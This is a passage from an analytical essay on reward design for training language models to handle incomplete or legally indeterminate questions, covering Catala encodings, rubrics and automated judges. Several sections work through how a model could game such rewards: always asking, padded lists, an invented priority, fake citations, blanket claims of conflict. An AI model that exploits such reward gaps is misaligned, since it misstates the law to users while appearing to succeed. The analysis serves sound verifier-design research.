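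Compared with plain training, the five-level reward lowered scores by 2.35 points on GSM8K, 0.80 on MATH-500 and 0.42 on AIME. "I don't know" training lowered all three scores by more. On two broader tests, the model trained with the five-level reward matched plain training on one (59.0 each) and scored slightly lower on the other (53.7 against 56.0).

The gain on incomplete problems over "I don't know" training is less impressive. A model that abstained on all 274 would score 50, so a score of 51.73 means the average response was worth barely more than an abstention. The larger Qwen3-14B did better, with 57.20 against 49.43. The scale also favours the new method, because it awards extra points for the two behaviours that only this method trained. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same categories for training and scoring, and they call for independent tests. The model learned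 to abstain early, while asking and conditional answers became common more slowly.

**The share of incomplete problems.** In smaller runs with 10,000 problems, Tong and colleagues varied how many were incomplete:

| Share incomplete | Incomplete problems | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49 | 63.33 |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14 | 60.83 |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10 | 52.56 |

The rewards help explain this trade-off. Suppose a model cannot tell complete problems from incomplete ones, a share p of them are incomplete, and it solves a share c of the complete ones. Suppose also that on a complete problem a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Then:

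- always answering earns (1 − p)c − p on average
- always asking earns p

Asking yields more reward than answering if c < 2p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of problems that are incomplete and c is the share of complete problems the model solves. When 10 per cent of problems are incomplete, asking is better only for a model that solves fewer than 22 per cent of the complete ones. At 30 per cent the threshold is 86 per cent, and at 50 per cent asking is better for any model. Real models can partly tell complete problems from incomplete ones, so they don't go to these extremes, but the losses at 50 per cent are in the direction the arithmetic suggests. A legal training set with many questions that omit the jurisdiction would carry the same risk.

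### Whether a question should earn the most in law

The ranking puts "In which region is the park?" above a full account of the law in every region, which is hard to justify for question C. Asking about the region requires knowing only that the answer might vary, while the conditional answer requires knowing both rulings and, for question D, calculating the $3,450. A model that knows neither ruling can therefore earn the full reward by asking.

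The ranking could train a model to stop giving the conditional answer. Suppose a model has stopped assuming a region and, under GRPO, writes four responses that ask for the region and four that give the correct conditional answer. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Each response that asks gets an advantage of +1, and each conditional answer gets −1, the same advantage that the account of the split got under the single Northern key in the first section.

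Asking the user may also fail to settle the matter. If the park is in a region without a ruling, the court there may still go either way. The result is also uncertain if the user knows where everything happened but the choice-of-law rule is open. In both cases the model eventually has to give several results, and asking only delays them.

But for some legal questions, asking the user for more information is clearly better. In one of Taranukhin and Shwartz's test prompts, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks about the deadline for a claim. Deadlines vary by location and may also depend on the lease and on when the tenant gave notice. A conditional answer covering every US state would be long and mostly useless to this tenant. The response they approve of explains what the deadline depends on, offers to describe the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks for the location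 and the date of notice.

The choice therefore seems to depend on how many branches the answer has and how easily the user can supply the fact. With two or three branches, I expect most users would be better off seeing all of them at once, perhaps followed by the question.

Tong and colleagues put each response into one category, so a response that fits two gets the reward of whichever the judge picks. Taranukhin and Shwartz's proposal handles this better because it lets one response combine several of six acts (answering, narrowing the claim, asking, warning, correcting a false premise and abstaining). The score is the F1 between the acts in the response and those that legal reviewers consider right for that question. A response that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero, regardless of its other acts. They designed the scheme for testing models, not training them, and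 have so far tried the labels only on 18 answers they wrote themselves.

Penalizing a stated assumption also suits mathematics better than law. If a model invents the number of points for a correct answer in the contest, its result is arbitrary. But "Assuming the park is in the North, $150" is true, and a reader in the South can see that it doesn't apply. Wang and Suresh recommend stating the assumption in this way when an answer covers only one country. Under the region-by-region score above, this answer would earn 0.33, while "$150" without the assumption would earn −0.33.

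A verifier could also reward a question only if the reply leads to a better answer. Tong and colleagues' training stops after the model asks, so it doesn't test whether the reply helps. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 432 Chinese civil judgments. A language model plays the client and replies from the facts of the case, and the tested model then predicts the court's verdict on each claim. Even after asking questions, the models predicted verdicts 23.84 per cent worse on average, in relative terms, than when they had the complete facts from the start. A reward based on that final prediction would give nothing for a pointless question, but it would bring back the single answer key, because each verdict comes from one court.

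### Legal questions with missing facts

People leave out other facts besides the jurisdiction. In a small experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, 16 students read about a case and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The eight law students included 86.6 per cent of the details that mattered to the dispute, and the other eight students included 68.1 per cent. Three advanced models that received incomplete descriptions explicitly pointed out the missing details to the user in only 4.2 to 7.3 per cent of cases.

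*InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tests whether models notice when a question about US law lacks a material fact. It has 58 complete questions and 144 incomplete variants, covers 24 jurisdictions, and uses annotations by practising lawyers. The main score is F2, which weights recall more heavily than precision.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on training new models, uses the same score for a similar test. In its example, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the question omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat. Suppose one model names only the state, while another names both missing facts and two irrelevant ones. F1 gives each model 0.67. F2 gives 0.56 to the first and 0.83 to the second, because it penalizes overlooking a missing fact more than asking for an unnecessary one.

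Used alone as a reward, F2 would therefore encourage padded lists. The complete questions discourage this, because the right response to them is a direct answer. None of the ten frontier models that *InsufficiencyBench* evaluates exceeded an F2 of 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44. Some models hedged on everything, and others invented the missing facts without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete questions and answered the complete ones directly.

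## An explicit verdict that the law is indeterminate

If no court in the user's region has ruled on scooters, more facts won't settle question C. A model can report this with an "indeterminate" verdict, which is a claim about the law. The claim is true of the scooter but would be false of the car in question A. "I don't know" is a statement about the model, so no statute or ruling can show that it is wrong.

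A verifier can grade the verdict against lawyers' labels or the result of running an encoding. Catala encodings are useful here because they can end without a value in two ways.

### How a Catala rule produces a conflict or an empty result

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, designed the language around a pattern they found in French and American statutes, where a general rule comes first and exceptions follow, sometimes much later in the text. A definition in Catala therefore has three parts:

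⟨exceptions | condition :- general value⟩

The program evaluates each exception, which comes out empty if its own condition is false. What happens next depends on how many exceptions have a value:

- If exactly one does, the program returns that value and ignores the general rule.
- If two or more do, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If none does and the general condition is true, the program returns the general value.
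- If none does and the general condition is false, the result is empty.

*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified income tax. The general rate is 20 per cent. Article 3 lowers it to 10 per cent for households that earn at most $10,000, and Article 4 lowers it to 15 per cent for households with three or more children. Neither article has priority over the other.

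| Household | Exceptions that apply | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000, no children | None | 20% |
| $50,000, three children | Article 4 | 15% |
| $8,000, no children | Article 3 | 10% |
| $8,000, three children | Articles 3 and 4 | Conflict |

The general rule here has no condition, so the result is never empty. If the 20 per cent rate covered only residents, a non-resident who earned $50,000 and had no children would get an empty result.

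Giving one article priority would remove the conflict. Goutagny and colleagues note that precedent might favour the reading that is better for the citizen, which would set the family's rate at 10 per cent. But they want a lawyer rather than a programmer to make that choice. Until one does, a verifier could mark the answer "indeterminate" as correct for the fourth household and incorrect for the other three.

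### Why an error is not yet a verdict

Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict error as an ambiguity in the law and an empty-result error as a gap. This works for the tax example but not always, because both errors describe the encoding, which may not match the law.

A conflict can come from a mistake in the code. Merigoux and colleagues attribute conflicts to "either programmer error, or a fatal flaw in the law". Goutagny and colleagues built a tool that searches for inputs on which a Catala program fails. To test it, they planted errors in 20 copies of an encoding of French housing benefits by removing exceptions, duplicating one, or reversing a condition. The tool found all 20, in 0.55 seconds on average. The planted errors did not change French law, so none of these failures was evidence of an open legal question.

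A real conflict can also make no difference to the answer. Catala stops whenever two exceptions apply, even if they give the same value. In the tax example, the first conflict the tool finds involves a household with no income and three children. The law doesn't settle whether its rate is 10 or 15 per cent, but the tax due is zero either way. A verifier would have to run the program once under each exception and compare the final results before accepting "indeterminate".

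Research on dates offers a model for this step. Adding a month to 31 January requires a rounding rule, because there is no 31 February. Under the German Civil Code, the period ends on the last day of the shorter month. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes an analysis for Catala programs that have no specified rule. The analysis tries to prove or disprove that the result is the same whichever way the program rounds. A missing rule makes a deadline indeterminate only if the choice of rounding can change the result.

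Empty results also don't reveal every gap in the rules. Catala treats every yes-or-no condition as false unless a rule makes it true, on the view that the law does the same. Suppose a programmer encodes "is a vehicle" as such a condition and writes rules only for cars and buses. For a scooter, the program returns "false" and a charge of $0, with no sign of a gap. The programmer could avoid this by encoding the scooter's status as a different type of data, with the options "vehicle" and "exempt", because Catala gives other types no default value.

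Catala can detect when rules conflict or no rule applies, but neither error appears if the encoding takes the doubtful classification as an input, as SARA does with marriage. Catala therefore can't detect that a word is vague.

The best real example comes from the housing benefits, which have one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom. Someone who shares a bedroom with roommates falls under both. Merigoux found this conflict by hand while writing the encoding and asked the responsible administrations about it, but they considered the case unlikely and gave no interpretation. Goutagny and colleagues' tool later found the same conflict while generating 186,390 test cases, and found no other error in that encoding. A program identified the facts that cause the conflict, and a person checked that no official interpretation resolved it, which together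 give good support for an "indeterminate" label.

Goutagny and colleagues know of no collection of Catala programs that produce conflicts, partly because existing programs are mature encodings of enacted law. Anyone who wanted to train a model on verdicts that the law is indeterminate would first have to build such a collection.

### A kernel that checks the shape of an argument

Heydari and Leowald propose a training system based on an extension of Catala. It has three layers:

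1. A language model translates statutes and precedents into the formal language, which adds obligations, permissions, prohibitions and date calculations to Catala.
2. A small program called the kernel checks the encoding. It looks for category mistakes, such as citing a case about remedies on a point of jurisdiction, and for errors that some input could trigger. It also asks a solver whether any input violates a stated constraint, for example that tax is never negative.
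3. A language model explains the result in ordinary language from the kernel's record of each step. A mistake at this stage can't change the result.

The kernel also supplies the reward for GRPO. An encoding that contains a category mistake earns nothing. Otherwise, it earns full marks if it passes a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples, and partial credit if it fails them.

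Heydari and Leowald promise a result that provably follows from the encoded rules when a question leaves no room for interpretation. For open-textured questions, they promise only that the argument covers every required step in the right order and that each step follows from the last.

The example is the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. Courts ask whether the activity is economic, whether the statute ties it to interstate movement, whether Congress made findings about its effects, whether the causal link is too weak, and whether the subject traditionally belongs to the states. The model must mark each factor "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and write a justification. The kernel then checks that all five factors are marked, in the right order, and that the marks are consistent. For instance, marking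 the statute's tie to interstate movement as "supports" is inconsistent, because such a case belongs in an earlier category and should not have reached this test.

The kernel does not check whether the activity really is economic. Five factors with three possible marks each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The consistency rule removes the 81 in which the second factor is marked "supports". The remaining 162 all pass, whether or not they favour Congress. If the reward depends only on these checks, the model can't learn which combinations the law permits.

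Heydari and Leowald's scheme has three marks for a factor, and none of them means that the law leaves the factor open. Even "neutral" is a judgment about how the factor weighs. The model can't express indeterminacy by leaving a factor blank either, because the kernel would treat the blank as an omission rather than a gap in the law. To reward an "indeterminate" verdict on a factor, the scheme would need a fourth mark and a way to check it.

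Heydari and Leowald say they have not benchmarked the architecture against other legal AI. They rely on the success of similar training in mathematics, where a proof checker supplies the reward, and on early results in law. In one, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into syntactically valid Catala 88.8 per cent of the time. Valid syntax isn't enough here, because a valid encoding can still contain a conflict that isn't in the statute.

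### How the reward could penalise a faithful encoding

Heydari and Leowald want a system that can identify "points of genuine legal contestation". Yet their examples of the kernel's checks include checking that every input produces a defined output and that the program has no conflicts. OCaml's *package catala* documents two similar checks for Catala, one for empty results and one for conflicts. These checks make sense for a benefits office, where an error means that the program can't calculate a family's payment. But if the statute itself contains a conflict, a faithful encoding of it fails the conflict check.

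Suppose one encoding of the income tax leaves Articles 3 and 4 with equal priority, while another invents a priority for Article 3. Heydari and Leowald suggest some weights for a more detailed reward, purely as an illustration. Suppose also that no test covers a poor family with three children, and that the invented priority forfeits all the credit for matching the statute's structure:

| Check | Keeps the conflict | Invents a priority |
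|---|---|---|
| No category mistakes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Static analysis, including freedom from conflicts | 0 | 0.2 |
| Assertions | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Constraints proved by the solver | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same structure as the statute | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The encoding that misstates the law scores higher. The gap is small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group with four encodings of each kind, the faithful ones get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. In Heydari and Leowald's design, the kernel's overall verdict also sets the sign of the reward. If a conflict counts as a failed verdict, the faithful encoding's reward is negative, although the advantages in this group are still −1 and +1.

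Resampling could make the problem worse. If all eight encodings keep the conflict and fail, the proposed pipeline samples again until the group contains some variation. The first encoding to pass might contain an invented priority, and it would get a large positive advantage.

The simpler three-tier reward has no stated criterion for freedom from conflicts. Under that version, both encodings would get full marks if the tests omit the family, so the model would learn nothing about the difference. Heydari and Leowald may also intend the conflict check only as a warning for a lawyer, with no effect on the score. They don't specify whether it affects the score, so anyone implementing their proposal would have to decide.

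One fix is to compare the conflicts in the encoding with a list that lawyers have confirmed. The tax encoding would pass only if it produced a conflict for low-income households with three or more children and for nobody else. The model would lose reward for inventing a priority or creating an accidental conflict. Heydari and Leowald already plan to send groups with mixed results to legal experts, who would correct them and add to the tests, so the experts could maintain this list too.

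They also argue that a model can't game the reward, because a sound verifier never rewards what it can't certify. That is true of the encoding, but the kernel certifies only that the encoding is free of conflicts, and the statute itself may still contain them. They acknowledge a gap between the law and its formalisation, but here the reward would encourage the model to widen it.

### Formal irresolution

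Nanda and colleagues focus on what a system should tell its user and do not propose a training reward. They use "formal irresolution" for a system's ability to recognise and communicate that the applicable law gives no determinate answer. Such a system could output a determinate answer, a structured account of competing obligations, or an admission that its search may be incomplete.

In the full version of their marine example, a research consortium relies on an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge to collect the samples on both sides of the boundary, and the company later takes the genetic data from open repositories. All three outputs apply to this one scenario:

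- **Determinate answer.** Under the BBNJ Agreement, states must notify a clearing house before the collection and ensure that the resources and data go into public repositories.
- **Competing obligations.** It is unsettled how the benefit-sharing duties of the Nagoya Protocol and the BBNJ Agreement fit together.
- **Incompleteness.** The search may have missed relevant provisions.

An "indeterminate" verdict should therefore apply to a specific point, not the whole scenario. Marking everything in this scenario as contested would be wrong, because the duty to notify is settled.

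The proposed system relies on the database of treaty provisions from the retrieval experiment. Each entry records who holds a legal position, whom it affects, and which of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's eight types it belongs to, such as a duty or a power. The entries should let a program detect that one actor has duties under two treaties, that the duties are incompatible, or that no treaty covers a point. The experiment tested only an earlier step, finding the relevant provisions.

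The best model had a recall of 0.53 and a precision of 0.77, so about a quarter of what it retrieved was irrelevant. The original study, *A Hohfeldian Knowledge Base for LLM-Assisted Legal Information Retrieval* (2025), concludes that the database's structure helps avoid irrelevant results, but that raising recall without lowering precision remains an open problem.

Low recall is especially damaging for this verdict because a system can't report a conflict unless it finds both conflicting provisions. If it finds each one 53 per cent of the time, independently, it finds both in 28 per cent of cases (0.53 × 0.53). In another 50 per cent it finds only one, and could easily present that provision as a determinate answer. The real figures may be worse, since the missed provisions were mainly benefit-sharing duties with overlapping conditions, where Nanda and colleagues say the interactions between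 treaties are most complex.

The worked example may omit a relevant provision. Article 13 of the treaty (*2023 BBNJ*, 2023) covers traditional knowledge associated with marine genetic resources beyond national jurisdiction. Nanda and colleagues don't cite it in their discussion of the conflict. The article may not settle how the company should share benefits, but a convincing verdict of indeterminacy would explain why it doesn't.

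The admission of incompleteness is a claim about the search. "Some provisions may be missing" is almost always true, so a verifier could rarely mark it wrong, and a model could add it to every answer. Nanda and colleagues also suggest a more specific warning that a verifier could check. The system should flag any article that a retrieved provision refers to but the search did not return.

### The ethical argument

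Nanda and colleagues consider formal irresolution an ethical requirement for systems used in high-stakes, fragmented areas of law. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. A language model always answers a legal question, whether or not the law settles it.
2. A single answer to an open question hides the choice between readings.
3. Hiding the choice harms people who can't check the answer.
4. The choice belongs to human legal actors.

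The first premise is too strong. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), models often answered "unknown" when asked to verify the relationship between two cases, even when the evidence was strong. But the argument still works with the weaker claim that models don't reliably separate open questions from determinate ones. Both needless "unknown" answers and overconfident answers support that claim.

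The second premise holds if the model presents its answer as settled law. But a model can give one answer and still disclose that the law is unsettled, as in "the better view is that the company owes a share, but the treaties don't settle it."

Nanda and colleagues support the third premise by pointing to small island states and Indigenous communities, which often lack specialised lawyers. They also cite research that found that language models' output on marine policy favours the positions of developed countries. If so, the hidden choices would tend to go against the same people. They call the harm "hermeneutical injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a lack of shared concepts that leaves some people's experience unintelligible. The term seems a poor fit, because lawyers can already state the competing reading in ordinary legal terms, and the community lacks access to that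 reading. The harm is still serious, because a community that is told it is owed nothing may never make its claim.

Wrongly reporting that the law is unsettled can hurt the same community. The Nagoya Protocol's duty to share benefits is much clearer for knowledge about resources from the coastal state's own waters. If a system calls that duty contested, the community may accept less than it is owed. The argument therefore supports accurate verdicts of indeterminacy, but not more frequent ones.

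The fourth premise is plausible if it means that a system must not present its own choice of reading as what the law requires. It would be much harder to defend if it barred the system from recommending a reading, because a community without a lawyer probably needs to know which argument is stronger.

### What the verdict has to state

A verdict of just "indeterminate" can be right by luck or for a bad reason. A verifier can test the verdict much better if the verdict also includes the source of the indeterminacy, the provision or term where it arises, and the remaining readings with their results. For the scooter in a region without a ruling, the verdict might read, "The ordinance doesn't define 'vehicle', and no court here has ruled on scooters. If a scooter is a vehicle, the charge is $150. If not, there is no charge."

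Each part catches different mistakes:

| Verdict on the scooter | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| The law doesn't settle this | Nothing to check beyond the label |
| Open, because the user hasn't said who owns the scooter | Source: a missing fact, and an irrelevant one |
| Open, because "overnight" is vague, so $150 or $0 | Place: three full nights are clearly overnight |
| Open, because "vehicle" is undefined, so $150, $75 or $0 | Readings: no reading gives $75 |

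The third verdict lists the right results, so a verifier that scored only the set of permitted results would give it full marks.

The other examples show how much of this an answer key can supply:

| Question | Source | Place | Readings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on $8,000 with three children | Conflict | Articles 3 and 4 | $800 or $1,200 |
| Housing benefit for a shared bedroom | Conflict | Rules on shared flats and on single bedrooms | The amount under either rule |
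| The community's share of the benefits | Conflict or gap | Nagoya Protocol and BBNJ Agreement | Results not specified |

In the tax example, a program can produce the whole entry once a lawyer has confirmed that the conflict is in the law. In the treaty example, however, Nanda and colleagues' output lists the competing obligations without stating what the company would owe under each reading, so a verifier could check which provisions a model names but not the result it gives under each reading.

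A verifier should be most lenient about the source of the indeterminacy. The treaty problem is partly a conflict and partly a gap, so the answer key could accept either label and still require the right place and readings.

Like a label, the verdict also has to specify the court and the date it applies to. Heydari and Leowald mention a dispute over whether a dredge is a "vessel". The question was open until 1992, when a federal appeals court classified a similar construction platform as a non-vessel. The court of appeals in the dredge case treated that precedent as decisive, but in 2005 the Supreme Court reversed and held that the dredge was a vessel. Between 1992 and 2005, "indeterminate" would have been the wrong verdict for a trial court in that circuit but a defensible one for the Supreme Court.

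## Partial credit for identifying conflicting authorities

A model learning to report open questions will mostly produce incomplete answers, some much better than others. An answer that cites both appeal rulings on scooters but treats the Northern one as the law everywhere misstates the law, though it still shows the reader that a contrary ruling exists.

### How law examiners mark a fork

In *Getting to Maybe*, a guide to US law exams, Fischl and Paul (2023) describe an exam issue as a fork in the road. The law forks when two rules could govern a case, or when one rule has two plausible readings. The facts fork when the rule is clear but the events could fall inside or outside a legal category. For example, an uncle who promises his nephew money for giving up smoking may have proposed a bargain or promised a gift.

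Their main example is a house sale in the imaginary land of Oz. The buyers mention that they will send their children to the local school, and the seller truthfully replies that her three children went there, but doesn't say that a fellow pupil badly beat her son. After a pupil stabs the buyers' daughter, they sue to undo the sale. Traditional property law lets a seller keep quiet about problems, while the modern rule in many states requires sellers to disclose hidden facts about the property that materially affect its value. Nobody knows which rule Oz follows, so the student must address both, as a model must when question C leaves out the region.

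According to Fischl and Paul, an answer that applies the old rule and dismisses the claim is unlikely to stand out. An answer that lists the forks and stops would pass at almost any law school, but would put the student in the lower middle of the class. To do better, a student has to explain why each issue is open, what difference it makes and what supports each way of resolving it. They advise students to argue both sides and to draw a conclusion where the question calls for one, so students don't seem to lose marks for choosing a side if they have taken the other side seriously.

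The preface to the first edition of *Getting to Maybe* (1999) adds that not knowing the right answer is very different from having no answer. An answer of "maybe" with reasons can earn high marks, while "I don't know" earns none. The book draws on two professors' teaching experience and doesn't measure how examiners mark, but its ranking of answers is a sensible starting point for a verifier.

### A rubric for question C

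A rubric is a list of separate requirements, each with its own points. For question C, the requirements could cover each ruling, what it held, where it binds and why the two conflict. Here are three answers to score:

- **Full account:** "The ordinance doesn't define 'vehicle', and the courts disagree about scooters. The Northern appeal court treats them as vehicles, so trial courts there must charge $150. The Southern appeal court doesn't, so trial courts there must charge nothing. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, which could decide either way."
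- **Names both, picks one:** "The Northern appeal court treats electric scooters as vehicles and the Southern appeal court doesn't. The Northern view is correct, so the charge is $150."
- **Names one:** "The charge is $150, because the Northern appeal court treats electric scooters as vehicles."

| Requirement | Points | Full account | Names both, picks one | Names one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Northern ruling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
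| States what it held | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that it binds only in the North | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the Southern ruling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| States what it held | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that it binds only in the South | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that the courts read an undefined term differently | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the result in each region and says that it is unsettled elsewhere | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
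| Total | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The scores in the previous sections don't distinguish between the last two answers. Both conclude that the charge is $150 everywhere, so both get an F1 of 0.67 and a region-by-region score of −0.33. But a scooter owner in the South can learn from the answer that names both rulings that her own appeal court disagrees with its conclusion, while the answer that names only one gives her no reason to check. The answer that names both should therefore score higher, but still well below a full account because its conclusion is wrong.

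Partial credit also gives the model something to learn from before it can write a full account. Suppose seven of eight answers name only the Northern ruling and one names both rulings. A verifier that accepts only a full account scores all eight 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the rubric, the answer that names both gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38.

The advantage changes as the model improves. If a later group has two full accounts, two answers that name both rulings and pick one, and four that name only one, the advantages are +1.68, −0.15 and −0.76, respectively. Training then slightly discourages answers of the second kind.

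This rubric works only if the question doesn't specify the region. If the park is in the North, "$150, because the Northern appeal court's ruling binds courts here" is a complete answer, but it would earn at most 3 of the 10 points. Mentioning the Southern ruling would be harmless but unnecessary. Points for identifying a conflict therefore have to depend on the label for the particular court, or the model will learn to report disagreements that don't affect the user.

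### What a program can check and what needs a judge

Some of these requirements need only a database, while others need someone to read the decisions:

| Requirement | Who can check it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The ruling exists | Program | A database of decisions |
| It was good law on the relevant date | Program | A citator, which records how later decisions treated each ruling |
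| It binds the court concerned | Program | A table of which courts bind which |
| The answer states the holding correctly | Judge | The text of the decision |
| The two holdings conflict | Judge | The facts and reasons of both cases |

The judge can be a lawyer or a language model, but *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gives a reason against also using a language model for the second row. It tests whether models can tell when a change in Korean law affects a case. In one task, the model reads a judgment and a description of a legal change, then chooses when the act and the trial must have happened for the court to reach a similar result. GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of the cases under the new law but only 5.3 per cent of those under the old law. At a higher setting, the figures were 74.7 and 42.7 per cent.

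In another task, models must identify why courts began deciding an issue differently. When a court had reversed its own precedent, the best model identified this as the reason 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. There were only 26 such questions, and Jung and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini Flash only at minimal or low reasoning effort, so newer models may do better. But they left out cases where the interpretation was controversial, which a verifier for open questions would handle most often. A citator is the safer choice, although a later court may overrule a decision on only one point, so the record has to specify which point was overruled.

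Whether two holdings conflict depends on how broadly one reads them, so no database can settle the question. Fischl and Paul ask whether *Hawkins v. McGee*, a famous contract case, governs damages for every broken contract, only for promises about medical treatment that goes wrong, or "just for 'hairy hands'". The scooter rulings raise the same problem. Suppose the Northern case concerned a heavy seated scooter and the Southern case a folding one that goes no faster than a jogger. The rulings contradict each other if read broadly, but a narrow reading makes them consistent, and a court elsewhere could then follow both.

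A lawyer can make this judgment once, when writing the answer key. An automated judge then only has to compare the model's explanation with the lawyer's. If the model offers a distinction the lawyer didn't consider, the judge needs legal judgment of its own to assess it, and a fixed rubric gives the new distinction no credit, even if it is sound. Fischl and Paul make a related criticism of IRAC, a popular four-step formula for exam answers (issue, rule, application, conclusion). They say they have never seen a lawyer or a judicial opinion handle a legal problem this way.

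### How current legal rubrics award points

Two recent benchmarks for Chinese law show how rubric scoring works at scale. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has about 12,500 rubric items for 850 questions. In the case analysis questions, each critical fact and each correct statute earns 5 points, and each step of reasoning earns 10. If one step depends on another, the answer earns credit only for taking them in the right order. In legal drafting, an answer loses 10 points for each wrong or invalid provision.

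The rubrics can reveal weaknesses that an overall grade hides. In one example, a judge without the rubric gave an answer 76.5 points out of 80, while a judge with the rubric gave it 49. But the judge scores each case analysis against a single reference answer, even though Shi and colleagues say that legal reasoning seldom has one correct answer. On a copyright question, for example, an answer earns credit for saying that images someone generated with prompts are human intellectual achievements. An answer that argued the opposite would not earn that credit, however good the argument.

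*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,337 yes-or-no items on 649 questions. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points, and negative items describe faults. The final score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn. The guidance for annotators comes close to the distinctions a verifier for open questions needs. It says a model should ask for more information if that could remove the uncertainty, state the uncertainty honestly if nothing can remove it, and give a definite answer if the law is clear enough.

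Neither benchmark has a category for contrary authority. The closest published item comes from a dispute over money that a man repeatedly sent to a friend and later claimed was a loan. An answer loses 8 points if it accepts, without question or counterargument, that the parties had agreed on a loan. This penalizes one-sidedness but doesn't require the answer to identify a conflicting ruling or statute. Under an item in a trademark case, by contrast, an answer doesn't get 7 points if its conclusion has the form "if..., then they committed the crime". That is right when the law and facts are clear, but a similar item on question C would penalize an answer for giving the full account.

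### Whether automated judges agree with lawyers

Both teams used a language model as the judge and compared it with three legal experts. Shi and colleagues tested at least a tenth of the questions in each legal field. Scores from their chosen judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, correlated with the experts' scores at 0.81 for case analysis, 0.72 for drafting and 0.86 for consultation. The choice of judge mattered for consultation, where GPT-5.1's correlation was only 0.47.

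Chen and colleagues instead compared how their judge and the experts ranked six models on 50 questions. The two rankings agreed on the order of 90 per cent of the pairs of models. That is good enough for a leaderboard, but training requires the judge to rank several answers by the same model to the same question, and those answers are usually much closer in quality. Neither team reports agreement on individual items, let alone on items about conflicting authorities.

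A uniformly strict judge does little harm in training, because under GRPO a deduction that applies equally to every answer has no effect. When Chen and colleagues used Kimi K2.6 as the judge instead of Qwen3.6-27B, the best model's score fell from 75.2 to 67.8 per cent, but the ranking hardly changed.

A judge strict about hedged wording is a bigger problem. In one published example, an answer could earn 7 points for saying that two men might be suspected of either of two crimes. The answer said their conduct was "more consistent with" the way courts assess those crimes. The judge gave it no points because it didn't directly say that the men might be suspected. Careful descriptions of unsettled law often use wording like this, so training with a literal judge could teach a model to avoid it.

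Neither team trained a model on its rubrics. Shi and colleagues list training as future work, and Chen and colleagues cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) as an example of using rubrics as a training signal. Rewarding a model during training for naming conflicting authorities is therefore still a proposal.

### Invented conflicts

If naming a conflict earns points, a model can earn them by making one up. It might cite a ruling that doesn't exist, claim that two compatible rulings clash, or add "some courts disagree" to every answer.

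Chen and colleagues want a judge to be able to assess each rubric item from the answer alone. Under that rule, an item such as "cites a contrary authority" would reward a convincing fake citation. The rubric therefore has to name the authorities that count, and the verifier should look up any others the answer cites. The verifier can deduct points for a ruling that doesn't exist and send a real but unlisted one to a lawyer.

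The main cost is the lawyers' time. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000 on 872 questions, or $177 each, before dropping about a quarter of them. At that rate, 10,000 training questions would cost almost $1.8 million, and lawyers would have to update the lists as the law changed.

Vague claims of disagreement need a different remedy, because they contain no citation to look up. The training set can include determinate questions like A and B, with a penalty for claiming a conflict that doesn't exist. Suppose a true claim earns g points, a false one loses k, and the model thinks a conflict exists with probability p. Making the claim pays on average if:

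p × g > (1 − p) × k, or p > k ÷ (g + k)

If a true claim earns 2 points, the penalty sets these thresholds:

| Points lost for a false claim | The claim pays if the model is more than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% sure |
| 2 | 50% sure |
| 8 | 80% sure |

If a fifth of the training questions contain a conflict and the penalty for falsely claiming one is below 0.5, a model can raise its average score by claiming one every time. A penalty of 8 would stop this, but it would also discourage a model from mentioning a real conflict when it is only 75 per cent sure. A moderate penalty seems best, because users can check a doubtful claim of conflict more easily than they can discover a conflict the model never mentioned.

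### False balance

A model can also make settled law look open by citing real but weak authorities. On question A, it might cite a commentator who thinks "vehicle" means only commercial vehicles, and conclude that the charge for a car is either $150 or nothing. The commentator exists, so checking the citation won't reveal the problem.

The verifier could borrow the weights in the US tax regulation on substantial authority, which gives no weight to overruled decisions or to opinions in treatises. An answer would earn points only for citing authorities above a certain rank, and it would also have to state how much weight each one carries. The disadvantage is that minority views can be right. Citing a persuasive argument from a treatise would earn nothing until a court adopted the argument, although a lawyer preparing an appeal would want to know about it.

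Court rank also helps little with question C outside the two regions. Both rulings come from appeal courts and neither is binding there, so one can be more persuasive only because of its reasoning, and assessing that reasoning again requires a judge.

Even a real conflict can be lopsided. If nine appeal courts treated scooters as vehicles and one didn't, "the courts are divided" would be true but misleading. An item could require the answer to say how many courts took each side, which a program can check against a complete list of the rulings. But a count exaggerates the majority's strength if eight of the nine simply followed the first.

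### Lists of citations

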